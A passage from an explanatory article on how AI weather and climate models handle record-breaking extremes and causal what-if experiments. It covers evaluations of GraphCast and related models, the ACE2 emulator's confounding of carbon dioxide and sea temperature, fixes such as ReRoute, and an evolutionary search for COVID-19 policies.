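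The cyclone experiment is strong evidence about cause, because the team changed only the training data. It is weaker evidence about the models forecasters use today, since FourCastNet is an older model that gives one forecast per starting state. The team expects newer models to fail similarly because they learn in much the same way, but has not retrained them, partly because of the cost. The experiment's jump from Category 2 to Category 5 is also larger than the one forecasters usually face, which is from the strongest storm on record to a slightly stronger one.

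### Real records in 2018 and 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested existing models instead of retraining them. For each point on land, they found the heat, cold and wind records in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke them. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. These came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave breaks records at many points and on several days.

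The AI models were GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (Fudan University). The physics-based model was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast. The AI models mostly did better over all days, but HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors were larger when an event exceeded the old record by more.

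Zhang's explanation, in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, is that AI models tend to stay within the extremes of their training data, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". Sebastian Engelke, who also worked on the study, concluded in a 2026 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

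### Why an average understates an extreme

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that much of the reported weakness comes from an unfair comparison. Training on squared error pushes a model towards the average of the possible futures, as in the earlier example of a storm that might hit either of two towns. HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it shows one possible future at full strength.

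Suppose that three days ahead a city has ten equally likely futures. In seven of them a sea breeze arrives and the temperature peaks at 37 °C. In the other three there is no breeze and it reaches 42 °C, which breaks the city's record of 40 °C. The average is

0.7 × 37 + 0.3 × 42 = 38.5

A model perfectly trained to minimize expected squared error forecasts 38.5 °C. It never forecasts a record in this situation, although one occurs three times in ten, and each time the forecast is 3.5 °C too low. The forecasts would seem to have a ceiling if someone looked only at the record days, but the errors average to zero over all ten futures.

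If the three hot futures instead reach 45 °C, the average rises to 39.4 °C, and the forecast is 5.6 degrees too low on record days. As Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues point out in *Beyond the record* (2026), an error that grows with the size of the record therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts have a ceiling either.

A forecast of 38.5 °C also leaves out the 30% chance of a record, which is well above the threshold for action at a hospital with a cost-loss ratio of one tenth. Messori and colleagues describe a cost-loss study of ECMWF's AI model and HRES on extreme temperature and wind that is consistent with this. HRES caught more of the extremes, so it was more valuable to users whose protection is cheap compared with their losses. Users with expensive protection benefited more from the AI model because it gave fewer false alarms.

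The averaging argument does not fully explain what Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose a physics-based run picks one of the ten futures at random. On record days it is exactly right three times in ten and 5 degrees too low the other seven. Its root-mean-square error on those days is √(0.7 × 5²), or about 4.2 degrees, compared with 3.5 for the average. A single run with no extra information should therefore have larger errors on record days than an ideal average, yet HRES had smaller ones. Either the AI models fell short of the ideal average, which is roughly what Zhang thinks, or HRES had some other advantage.

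In the reply, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was hotter than the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of record cases. They attribute this to a single run not shrinking towards the average. But a run picked at random would be hotter than the average only about half the time, which points to another advantage for HRES. HRES ran at a finer resolution than the ensemble in 2022, and the team checked both against HRES's own starting fields, which probably explains part of the difference.

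Whether AI models or HRES better predict record-breaking weather can depend on the data used to check the forecasts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting state of its real-time forecasts. HRES still did better when they checked versions of the AI models against that analysis too. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using forecasts two days ahead. For heat and cold records, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors against the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both, which makes the wind finding more robust than the temperature finding.

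### How much a single forecast reveals

If 42 °C has followed three in ten forecasts of 38.5 °C, a forecaster can read a new forecast of 38.5 °C as a 30% chance of a record 42 °C. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues converted forecasts into probabilities this way for HRES and the three AI models that Zhang and colleagues had tested.

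At each location, their method finds the probabilities that best fit all the forecasts and the outcomes that followed. The only restriction is that a higher forecast can never lower the chance of a high outcome. The team then scored these probabilities for 2020, counting both false alarms and missed records. GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time on every kind of monthly record, including temperature, wind, rain and air pressure.

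This shows that GraphCast's forecasts contain useful information about records, even where the predicted values are too mild, but not that anyone could have issued good warnings from them. The team fitted the probabilities to the same year it scored. A forecaster would have to fit them to earlier years, and then the method would give every new record a probability of zero, because it can only use outcomes that have already happened. The advantage may not be general either. In parallel work on 2022, with Zhang as a co-author, HRES scored best at short lead times by the same method, and neither side was consistently better at longer ones.

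### Ensembles against ensembles

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem of averages by comparing ensembles. They used forecasts, up to five days ahead, of temperature near the ground for all land areas in 2022. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum in ERA5 for the same place, month and time of day. The AI ensembles were Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of Google DeepMind's earlier model GenCast.

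The team also tested a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, since weather services rarely use raw output. For each place and lead time, the correction adjusts the ensemble's average and spread to fit its past errors, here those of 2018 and 2019:

corrected average = a + b × ensemble average + seasonal term

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The table shows how often a record was hotter than every member of an ensemble. The last column gives the number of records that occurred divided by the number implied by forecasts made three days ahead. A value above 1 means the ensemble predicted too few records.

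| Ensemble | Members | Records above every member | Records that occurred / records forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | 50 | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 51 | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 64 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 56 | 11–21% | about 0.95 |

The raw physics-based ensemble missed far more records than the AI ensembles did. Ensemble size can't explain the gap. A larger ensemble is more likely to include one very hot member, but the corrected ensemble has only 51 members and missed as few records as WeatherNext 2. The simple correction removed most of the misses, which suggests that the raw ensemble missed records because its forecasts were too cool and too narrowly spread, not because its equations cannot produce record heat.

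But the corrected ensemble achieved this partly by predicting too many records. A better comparison uses the Brier score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if not, and lower scores are better. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics-based ensemble by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected physics-based ensemble by 14%. The AI ensembles still scored better than the corrected one, but by much less than they seem to beat the raw one when judged by the count of missed records.

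In London on 19 July 2022, one of the cases behind these figures, the noon temperature was above every member of the physics-based ensemble in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours before. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. They were not better everywhere that day, as their early forecasts for Brussels were too hot.

The scores above use ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth, and Google had trained the operational AI models partly on that analysis. When the team switched to ERA5, the AI advantage shrank and in some cases reversed. For example, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time. The two datasets often differ on where records occurred. ERA5 has about 623,000 cases for 2022 and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both.

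The team therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, and the AI ensembles again did better than the physics-based ensemble. Still, 50 to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A forecast for a grid cell more than 20 kilometres wide can easily miss the peak at one thermometer. A city that used the hottest member of any of the AI ensembles as its worst case would have planned for too little heat in about half of these cases.

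### How unfamiliar the records were

A model trained on the whole globe may have already seen weather that would set a record at one particular place. A 40-degree afternoon breaks records in London but is ordinary summer weather in Seville. This may be why studies of real records can favour AI while the cyclone experiment does not. Sun and colleagues removed a whole kind of storm from the training data, and the networks performed much better when it was removed from only one ocean. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still be limited in how far they can extrapolate, but claim that any such limits do not currently make AI ensembles worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat.

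Some of the 2022 records may have had local precedents in the training data. Wessel and colleagues define records by the years up to 2017, but according to Van Velthoven and colleagues, Google trained the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the public 2022 forecasts on data through 2021. A 2022 temperature that counts as a record could already have occurred at the same place in 2019.

Van Velthoven and colleagues closed this gap by using records up to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based one, and added cold and wind. All four did better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days, when checked against ERA5. Their advantage on heat grew when the team counted only temperatures well beyond the old record. But there were only 28 cases of heat at the most extreme level that year, and neighbouring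 cases can belong to the same heatwave. For wind, one of the four was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

The same team found that, for heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record fell. It was better mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. This is useful, since people stop listening to a service that keeps predicting records that never come, but it is different from correctly predicting the records that do occur.

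Cyclone winds remain a weak point for AI ensembles. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three of them on 178 cyclones of hurricane strength. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the location better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds. One probable cause is the training data, because ERA5 understates the strongest winds and a model can reproduce that error without extrapolating.

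Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of extreme weather in November 2026 and still concluded that physics-based models are better for record-breaking events. Their review covers only journal articles, so it leaves out the October comparisons of ensembles, and nearly all its evidence on record-breaking events concerns AI models that give a single forecast. For record heat, the ensemble results are more relevant to a warning service, and they favour AI. There is no comparable case for trusting AI alone to predict the peak winds of an unprecedented cyclone. Retraining an ensemble model without the strongest events in its training data would show whether ensembles can extrapolate where FourCastNet could not, but none of the October studies did this.

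### Training on simulated extremes

Giving rare events more weight in the loss function, as engineers often do, would not have helped FourCastNet, because no weight can make up for a storm that isn't in the data. Making the network obey the laws of physics would not have helped either. In a real cyclone, the force from the pressure difference nearly balances the forces from the wind's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet broke this balance near the storm's centre about equally whether or not it had trained on strong cyclones, so the broken balance cannot explain why only one version failed.

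The group prefers to add the missing storms by simulating them. An ordinary physics-based simulation would take far too long to produce a once-in-a-thousand-years storm, so the researchers use a rare event sampling algorithm, which runs many simulations side by side and concentrates the computing on those that seem to be heading for an extreme. A fast AI model can predict which ones those are, but the physics-based model still computes the storm itself. Engineers can then add the result to the AI model's training data. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) describes one such combination of AI and rare event sampling, built on a climate model called PlaSim.

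In April 2026 the group announced, in a release carried by Smart Cities Dive, that as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of such events. The release gives no error figures, so how much of the gap this closes is unclear. If the physics-based model makes its strongest cyclones too weak or too large, the AI model will also learn that error, and there is no real storm of that strength to check it against.

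## A climate emulator asked what would happen if one cause changed

The record-breaking storms and heat of 2018 to 2022 lay outside AI models' training data, but researchers hadn't chosen those conditions. Climate scientists often want to choose a change and ask what the atmosphere would do, for example if the whole ocean were four degrees warmer or if carbon dioxide had stayed at its 1940 level. Records of past weather don't directly show the effects of such interventions.

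Researchers can answer such questions with physics-based climate models, but these run slowly. ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, runs about 130 times as fast as a comparable physics-based model and reproduces the climate of the past 80 years well. But it has made badly wrong predictions when researchers changed only the sea temperature or only the carbon dioxide. The case is unusually well documented because ACE2's developers reported many of these failures themselves and then investigated the cause.

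### How ACE2 works

ACE2 moves forward in six-hour steps, like the weather models. At each step it takes in the current state of the atmosphere: temperature, moisture and wind in eight layers, along with pressure and a few other values at the surface, on a grid with cells about 110 kilometres wide at the equator. It also takes in outside conditions, namely sea surface temperature, sea ice, incoming sunlight, the average concentration of carbon dioxide, and fixed maps of land and mountains. In simplified form it computes

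next state = F(current state, sea surface temperature, carbon dioxide, other conditions)

ACE2 takes sea surface temperature as an input at every step instead of predicting the ocean. The user usually supplies observed temperatures but can supply invented ones, so sea surface temperature is an obvious place to intervene.

Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2025) trained one version of ACE2 on the ERA5 reanalysis and another on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model from NOAA. They trained the network to predict only two steps, or 12 hours, ahead. They then ran both versions from 1940 to 2020, about 118,000 steps, and both followed the long-term warming closely. For yearly global temperature, the ERA5 version scored 0.93 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. Two runs of SHiELD that differ only in their starting weather score 0.97 against each other, so there was little room to do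 better.

The results also held up for 2001 to 2010, a decade that ACE2 wasn't trained on. The difference between the SHiELD version's average climate for those years and SHiELD's own was typically only 1.1 to 1.5 times the difference between two SHiELD runs. ACE2 also reproduced how rainfall shifts during El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that comes every few years. The ERA5 version produced about 28% too many tropical cyclones, but by the usual standards ACE2 is a very good emulator.

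### Three wrong answers

Watt-Meyer and colleagues reran the SHiELD version of ACE2 with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level while the sea warmed as it had historically. The air near the surface should still have warmed. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) explains that a warmer sea heats the air above it, and that this warmer, moister air then carries the warming to land. Physics-based models reproduce the historical warming this way even with carbon dioxide at its pre-industrial level. ACE2, however, failed to reproduce much of the warming, mostly over land at high latitudes. When Ai2 researchers later repeated the test with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, ACE2 warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020.

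ACE2 did get the stratosphere right. More carbon dioxide directly cools the stratosphere, and ACE2's stratosphere stopped cooling when the researchers held carbon dioxide fixed.

Another standard experiment warms the sea by 4 °C everywhere without changing carbon dioxide. Physics-based models predict about 4 °C of warming over the sea and more over land. ACE2 predicted slight warming over the sea and cooling over land. Watt-Meyer and colleagues found a similar pattern with much smaller changes in sea temperature.

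The last failure concerns ACE2-SOM, a variant that Ai2 connected to a slab ocean, a very simple ocean that stores heat but has no currents. It was trained on SHiELD simulations that had already settled at one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level. It did well at three times that level, which was not in its training data, and reasonably well when carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years. The researchers then quadrupled carbon dioxide instantly. In SHiELD, the stratosphere takes about 60 days to cool, and the lower atmosphere warms gradually as the sea does. ACE2-SOM jumped almost at once towards the climate it had learned to associate with four times the carbon dioxide. Its stratosphere reached that state in under 15 days and its lower atmosphere in about 90. Only the slab ocean warmed at a realistic pace, because its stored heat limits how fast it can change.

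Global rainfall in that run also fell by almost 1 millimetre a day, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, attribute this mainly to a correction that keeps the model's water budget balanced. The model suddenly added far too much moisture to the air, and the correction compensated by reducing rainfall, so the drop was not a reliable forecast of drought.

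### How a perfect fit can be wrong

Clark and colleagues blame the training data, in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide rise and fall together. A small example shows how much damage this can do. Let y be the warming of the air, S the warming of the sea and C the rise in carbon dioxide, in convenient units, and suppose the truth is

y = 1.0 S + 0.1 C

The small coefficient of C is the effect of carbon dioxide when the sea stays unchanged. Most of carbon dioxide's effect on the surface comes later, through warming the sea, so it shows up in S.

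Now suppose that C equals S in every training example. Every example then satisfies y = 1.1 S, so a model of the form y = aS + bC fits them all exactly if a + b = 1.1. The true values of a and b fit the data no better than any other pair with that sum. A training method that keeps weights small, as many do, will set both a and b to 0.55.

| Fitted model | Error on past data | Predicted y if S rises by 4 and C stays fixed | Predicted y if C rises by 4 and S stays fixed |
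|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 S + 0.1 C (the truth) | 0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 S + 0.55 C | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| −0.2 S + 1.3 C | 0 | −0.8 | 5.2 |

With the even split, the model predicts 2.2 when the answer is 4.0, although it has passed every test on past data. The model in the last row also fits the past data perfectly, but it predicts that the air cools when the sea warms. The right-hand column corresponds to the overnight quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In that case, a model that attributes too much warming directly to carbon dioxide immediately predicts warming that should occur only as the sea heats up.

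Testing on held-out data would not reveal the error, just as it would not for the catalyst in the chemical records. Statisticians call inputs like these confounded. The same problem occurs in epidemic records when governments close schools and ban gatherings in the same week.

Real data are less limiting than the example, because the sea also warms and cools for reasons unrelated to carbon dioxide. El Niño is the clearest case, and ACE2 handles it well. The developers also trained a version of ACE2 on another physics-based model, EAMv3, and used that version to estimate how the Earth's balance of incoming and outgoing radiation responds to changes in sea temperature. Ai2's *New applications of ACE2* reports that the emulator did this "surprisingly well", though not quite accurately enough to replace EAMv3. This fits the diagnosis, since ACE2 seems to do better on changes that have happened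 separately in the past and worse on warming of the whole ocean, which has always come with rising carbon dioxide.

Carbon dioxide will not quadruple overnight, but some real proposals would also stop carbon dioxide and sea temperature from rising together. Reflecting sunlight into space, for example, would cool the sea while carbon dioxide stayed high.

### Taking carbon dioxide away

The simplest response is to remove the input that causes the problem. In the example, a model given only S learns y = 1.1 S. For a sea warming of 4, it predicts 4.4, close to the true 4.0. The model can answer the question about the sea, but it can no longer predict the effect of carbon dioxide.

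Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, ran something close to this experiment on a larger scale. They compared eight AI climate models from six groups, trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 (with small departures for one model) and tested on 2015 to 2024. The rules barred carbon dioxide as an input because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorize when events such as the large El Niños happened.

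On past climate the AI models did well. Most came closer to ERA5's average climate than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, although that model had no direct tuning to ERA5. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls this kind of historical test "necessary but insufficient", and the rest of the comparison bears it out. When Henn and colleagues warmed the sea by 2 °C and 4 °C, the models disagreed widely:

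- NeuralGCM-HRD, from Google, and DLESyM, from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, came fairly close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land.
- ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen warmed the land, but no more than the sea.
- ACE2.1 (the version of ACE2 without carbon dioxide), cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 warmed the sea too little and cooled the land.

ACE2.1 simulated cooling over land even though it had no carbon dioxide input, so confounding with carbon dioxide can't be the whole explanation of that failure. Four degrees of uniform warming is also far outside the training data. Yermakov and colleagues point out that the sea's long-term trend is small next to its seasonal and year-to-year swings, which leaves a network little to learn from. Henn and colleagues suspect that the network's design matters too.

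ACE2.1 also underestimated the observed warming, whereas the earlier ERA5 version, which received carbon dioxide as an input, had reproduced it. Henn and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing input, which means that some of ACE2's success in reproducing past warming came from being given the carbon dioxide level.

The results of the two best performers need a closer look. Sea surface temperature has no value over land, so DLESyM's designers fill in the continents with values from the neighbouring sea, and the warming experiment raised those values by 2 °C or 4 °C as well. An input marks which cells are land, but this does not force the model to ignore the filled-in values, so some of its realistic land warming may have come directly from them. NeuralGCM-HRD does not need filled-in values. It calculates the large-scale flow of air from physical equations and uses a network for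 the rest, which may be why it extrapolates better. But a different version of NeuralGCM warmed only a third as fast as ERA5 in runs covering 1989 to 2019, according to *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Zhang, 2026). Predictions for a world with a sea 4 °C warmer can also be compared only with what physics-based models lead scientists to expect, because there is no true answer to check them against.

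### Simulating the missing combinations

Clark and colleagues addressed the confounding directly. In the small example, one extra data point with S = 1, C = 0 and y = 1.0 rules out every fit except the true one. The historical record has no such point, but a physics-based model can produce as many as needed.

They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each. In every run the sea warmed by 1 °C a year. Carbon dioxide jumped to a new random level every 30 days, according to the formula

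level = 2ⁿ × central level

where n is a random number between −2 and 2. The central level was one, two or four times that of 1997, depending on the run. The concentrations could therefore fall anywhere between about 90 and 5,800 parts per million. These are absurd atmospheres, and deliberately so, because the sea temperature in them tells the network nothing about the carbon dioxide.

The new emulator trained on 90 simulated years: 30 of historical climate, 30 of climates that had settled at different carbon dioxide levels, and 30 with random carbon dioxide. A control model also trained on 90 years, but with more of the first two kinds in place of the random runs, so any difference between the two models comes from the kind of data and not the amount. The team also trained versions with and without a rule that the model must conserve energy.

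With the sea 4 °C warmer, the new model's map of warming typically differed from SHiELD's by 0.22 °C and showed the extra warming over land in the right places. The control model did better than the old ACE2 but was still clearly wrong. The team also tested an overnight quadrupling of carbon dioxide from 36 different starting dates. The new model followed SHiELD's gradual adjustment at every level of the atmosphere they examined, while the control model still changed too fast and had not settled into the right climate after ten years. The energy rule helped the control model somewhat but made little difference once the random data were included.

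In the mildest test, however, with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, the control model also predicted surface warming reasonably well. Someone who checked only that case would have concluded that the random runs were unnecessary.

This is strong evidence that the missing combinations were a large part of the problem. But it concerns only how well the emulator imitates SHiELD, and the remedy assumes that SHiELD itself responds correctly. Zhang, at the University of Illinois, shows that these emulators closely reproduce SHiELD's errors. Between 2001 and 2010, SHiELD produced 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the threshold. On years left out of its training, the new emulator matched SHiELD's hot-day counts to within 1.4%. An official who used the emulator to plan for heat would therefore get nearly the same excess of hot days.

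The emulator also adds a fault of its own, because none of the ACE2 models that Zhang tested tracks soil moisture, and dry soil keeps heating the air for weeks. In the northern summer, the link between land temperatures 20 to 30 days apart was only 28 to 55% as strong in these models as in their training data. So the new model's good results for carbon dioxide don't carry over to questions such as how a dry spring would affect a July heatwave.

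Clark and colleagues list other limits. They separated only carbon dioxide from sea temperature, so methane and the fine particles in polluted air would need their own simulations. When the model runs with the slab ocean, sea ice follows the same yearly cycle whatever the carbon dioxide level. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the new model was stable until year 506, when its stratosphere lost almost all its water. The simulated world then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years for no physical reason. The team does not yet know why, though the random data do not seem to be the main cause.

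### Supplying the known physics

ERA5 describes our one Earth, so nobody can rerun it with randomly chosen carbon dioxide levels. ReRoute, a method Yao and colleagues published in October 2026, is meant for this situation. The researchers supply the part of the physics they already know instead of running new simulations.

Yao and colleagues start with a trained emulator and freeze the carbon dioxide value it sees at a reference level, so the network can no longer use carbon dioxide as a stand-in for anything else. The real value comes back in through a separate formula, which gives only the immediate effect:

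prediction = network(state, reference carbon dioxide, other conditions) + known direct effect of the actual carbon dioxide

They then train the network a little more on the same data so that it adjusts to the new arrangement. The formula describes how carbon dioxide changes the heating and cooling of the air by radiation. The network still predicts all the resulting changes, such as those in wind, moisture and rain, as it steps forward in time.

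In the small example, someone who knows that the direct effect of carbon dioxide is 0.1 C can subtract it from y. That leaves 1.0 S, and the network learns the right number. The result depends on how accurate the formula for the direct effect is. If the researcher believes it is 0.3 C, the network learns 0.8 S and predicts 3.2 for a sea warming of 4. The correct answer is 4, so 3.2 is wrong but closer than 2.2.

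The team first tried this on a simulated substance drifting and spreading in a fluid, whose exact behavior is known. The speed of drift and the rate of spreading were almost perfectly correlated in the training data (0.989). When the researchers varied the two separately, ReRoute cut the error by up to 89.6%. This is close to a best case, because the formula they supplied was the exact solution for each step.

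The climate tests are more telling. The researchers applied ReRoute to Clark's control model, the one without random carbon dioxide data, and compared the two with SHiELD:

| Test | Change in error with ReRoute |
|---|---|
| Historical climate, 2012–2020 | slightly lower (0.0359 to 0.0327) |
| Carbon dioxide fixed, sea warming as observed | slightly higher (0.0311 to 0.0330) |
| Overnight quadrupling of carbon dioxide | 18.2% lower |
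| Random carbon dioxide | 31.8% lower (0.1135 to 0.0775) |

ReRoute helps most where the model is furthest from its training data, and makes little difference elsewhere. The remaining error is still large, and on the random runs it is more than twice the error under historical conditions. Simulating the missing combinations seems better for anyone with a trustworthy simulator and the resources to run it.

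For the version of ACE2 trained on ERA5, Yao and colleagues fixed carbon dioxide at its 1940 level and found that ReRoute kept much more of the surface warming than the original. They call this a qualitative test because nobody knows exactly what that world would have looked like.

They also prove, with the core of the argument checked by computer, that the method can recover the effect of an intervention from ordinary records. The proof assumes that the changed input acts only through the supplied formula, and that the records show enough of the system's responses to determine the new one. It covers one input at a time and a formula that doesn't depend on the system's state. The first assumption is plausible for carbon dioxide because radiation physics is well understood, but it would be much harder to defend for a school closure. The researchers say nobody should use ReRoute's output as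 direct guidance for policy.

### Hiding inputs during training

Yermakov and colleagues, also at Ai2, tried to stop the emulator from relying too heavily on any single input. At each training step they masked up to 20 of its 44 input channels, chosen at random, and made the network predict everything from the rest. They followed the intercomparison's rules, so carbon dioxide was not an input. Both the masked and the ordinary model received temperatures as differences from the global average, which was a separate input.

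Masking made the model better at reproducing past warming. From 1979 to 2008, the masked model's warming trend was too low by 0.015 °C per decade, compared with 0.061 for the ordinary model. From 2015 to 2024, a period neither model was trained on, the masked model still warmed too slowly, by 0.18 °C per decade, compared with 0.28 for the ordinary model. Masking also made the model's predictions of the total water in the air worse.

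These results don't show that masking can separate two causes, because the sea and carbon dioxide kept rising together between 2015 and 2024. In the small example, a model trained with C hidden learns that y = 1.1 S, and one trained with S hidden learns that y = 1.1 C. Both equations fit the past, but neither determines how much of the effect to attribute to each cause when the model has both inputs. Masking assumes that the remaining inputs already contain the right relationship and that the network was failing to use it. That assumption is reasonable for following the observed trend, but it is not enough for predicting an intervention in which the two causes stop rising together.

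### Destination Earth

The European Union's Destination Earth programme, run by ECMWF, the European Space Agency and the satellite agency EUMETSAT, is building digital twins of the climate and of extreme weather. Some of its simulations are what-if experiments that replay a recent event, such as a heatwave, in a warmer world. The researchers keep the large-scale winds close to those observed and change the background climate, so that the same weather pattern passes over a warmer sea. In the programme's first phase, which ended in 2024, these experiments used physics-based models rather than learned ones.

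Learned emulators are an obvious next step for such a service, since users would like an answer in minutes. Researchers can check a replay in today's climate against observations, but they have none for the warmer version. ACE2 passed the test in today's climate but failed the one in a warmer climate. An emulator for this purpose should therefore have to match physics-based runs held out of training, including some in which only one condition changes.

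Wang and colleagues' forest emulator, built with digital twins of the Earth in mind, shows why it matters to test changes to one cause at a time. When the researchers altered tree growth in mature forests, the predicted biomass hardly changed. Felling tall trees does remove biomass, but mature forests change height slowly, so the training data probably had few large changes to learn from.

For now, a sensible way to use a fast climate emulator is to screen many scenarios with it, then rerun the few that matter in a physics-based model before anyone acts on them. These reruns catch scenarios that the emulator wrongly favoured but miss good ones that it wrongly rejected, so modellers should also rerun a random sample of the rejects.

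## Searching for epidemic policies inside a learned model

Several groups have trained simulators on records of COVID-19 cases and government restrictions, then used an algorithm to search each simulator for the policies with the best predicted results. This leaves the choice of scenario to the algorithm. A climate researcher who warms the sea by 4 °C in an emulator makes that choice personally, and can consider whether to believe the prediction.

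In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the IT company Cognizant built a system that searches a learned model for epidemic policies, which led to an international contest with $500,000 in prizes. In a more recent system, EpiWorld, a language model proposes the policies. Governments have used forecasts that came out of the contest, but none of these projects reports a government enacting a policy found by a search. The evidence that the policies work therefore comes from simulators, usually the same one the algorithm searched.

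### Cognizant's case predictor

In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) describe the first part of Cognizant's system, a neural network that predicts cases. They trained it on a University of Oxford dataset of each country's daily confirmed cases and restrictions. There are eight kinds of restriction, each with a strictness level. School closing, for example, runs from 0 (no measures) to 3 (all schools closed).

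The network predicts a daily growth factor, which is the number of new cases divided by the number the day before, averaged over a week and adjusted for people who have already been infected. It has two branches:

predicted growth = (1 − g) × h

The h branch uses growth over the past 21 days to estimate how fast the epidemic would spread without restrictions. The g branch uses the restrictions over the same 21 days to estimate how much they slow the spread, as a number between 0 and 1. If h is 1.10 and g is 0.2, the growth factor is 0.88, so cases fall by 12% a day. The model then uses each day's prediction as input for the next day's.

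The researchers trained the network only on data from before 7 May 2020 and tested it on 7 to 20 May in the 20 countries with the most cases. Its prediction of each country's total new cases over the two weeks was off by 42% on average, compared with 64% for a simple linear model. Two other standard methods were almost as accurate as the network one day ahead but were off by 71% and 95% over the two weeks, so accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to accuracy on longer forecasts.

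The policy search relied on 180-day forecasts. If the daily growth factor is 1% too high, predicted daily cases are about 15% too high after two weeks, but six times the correct number after 180 days (before allowing for immunity). The researchers had no real data to check a forecast that long, because the pandemic had barely lasted 180 days.

### Breeding policies

The second part of the system is another neural network, which sets policy. It takes in the past 21 days of growth and gives a level for each of the eight restrictions. Nobody knows the right levels, so there are no correct answers to train it on. Miikkulainen and colleagues used an evolutionary search instead:

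1. The computer creates 250 policy networks with random weights.
2. Each one sets restrictions for 180 days in 20 countries, while the predictor estimates the cases that would follow.
3. Each network gets two scores, for average predicted cases and for the average total strictness of its restrictions, a stand-in for economic cost. Lower is better on both.
4. The best 6% survive unchanged. The rest of the next generation comes from mixing the weights of good networks and randomly altering some of them.

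The search ran for 110 generations, which took about 72 hours on one computer. It evaluated up to 27,500 candidate policies, using roughly 100 million one-day predictions, and produced a set of policies that balance cases against restrictions differently. A politician could choose among them.

To keep cases flat, the policies could lift most restrictions but had to keep those on schools and workplaces for much longer. Some policies also opened and closed workplaces in alternate weeks, which the researchers call creative and surprising.

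An alternating-week policy is the kind to distrust when a search produces it. The records up to May 2020 probably contained few examples of it, so the predictor was extrapolating. The cost score also ignored the expense of switching, such as what a business spends on repeatedly closing and reopening. The policy might still be a good idea, and Portugal and France later used weekly patterns for a time.

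The predictor also greatly underestimated Italy's cases when the researchers started it from 16 March 2020 with the country's lockdown in place. They suggest that Italians may not have followed the rules strictly at first, or that an older population was more susceptible. They present the system as a proof of concept, and write that a particular country could not yet rely on it to decide when to lift a particular restriction.

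### Why the records mislead

Governments tighten restrictions when cases are rising, which makes restrictions look less effective than they are. Suppose closing schools cuts the weekly growth factor by 20%. In one region, the growth factor would be 1.5 without closures, so the government closes the schools and it falls to 1.2. In another region, the growth factor is 1.0 and the schools stay open. In the records, cases rise by 20% a week where schools are closed and hold steady where they are open. A model trained only on these records will predict that closing schools makes the disease spread faster.

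Cognizant's designers ruled out that conclusion by forcing the weights in the g branch to be zero or positive (apart from one constant), so a stricter restriction can never raise predicted growth. They present this constraint mainly as a way to learn from little data, and don't claim that it removes the bias.

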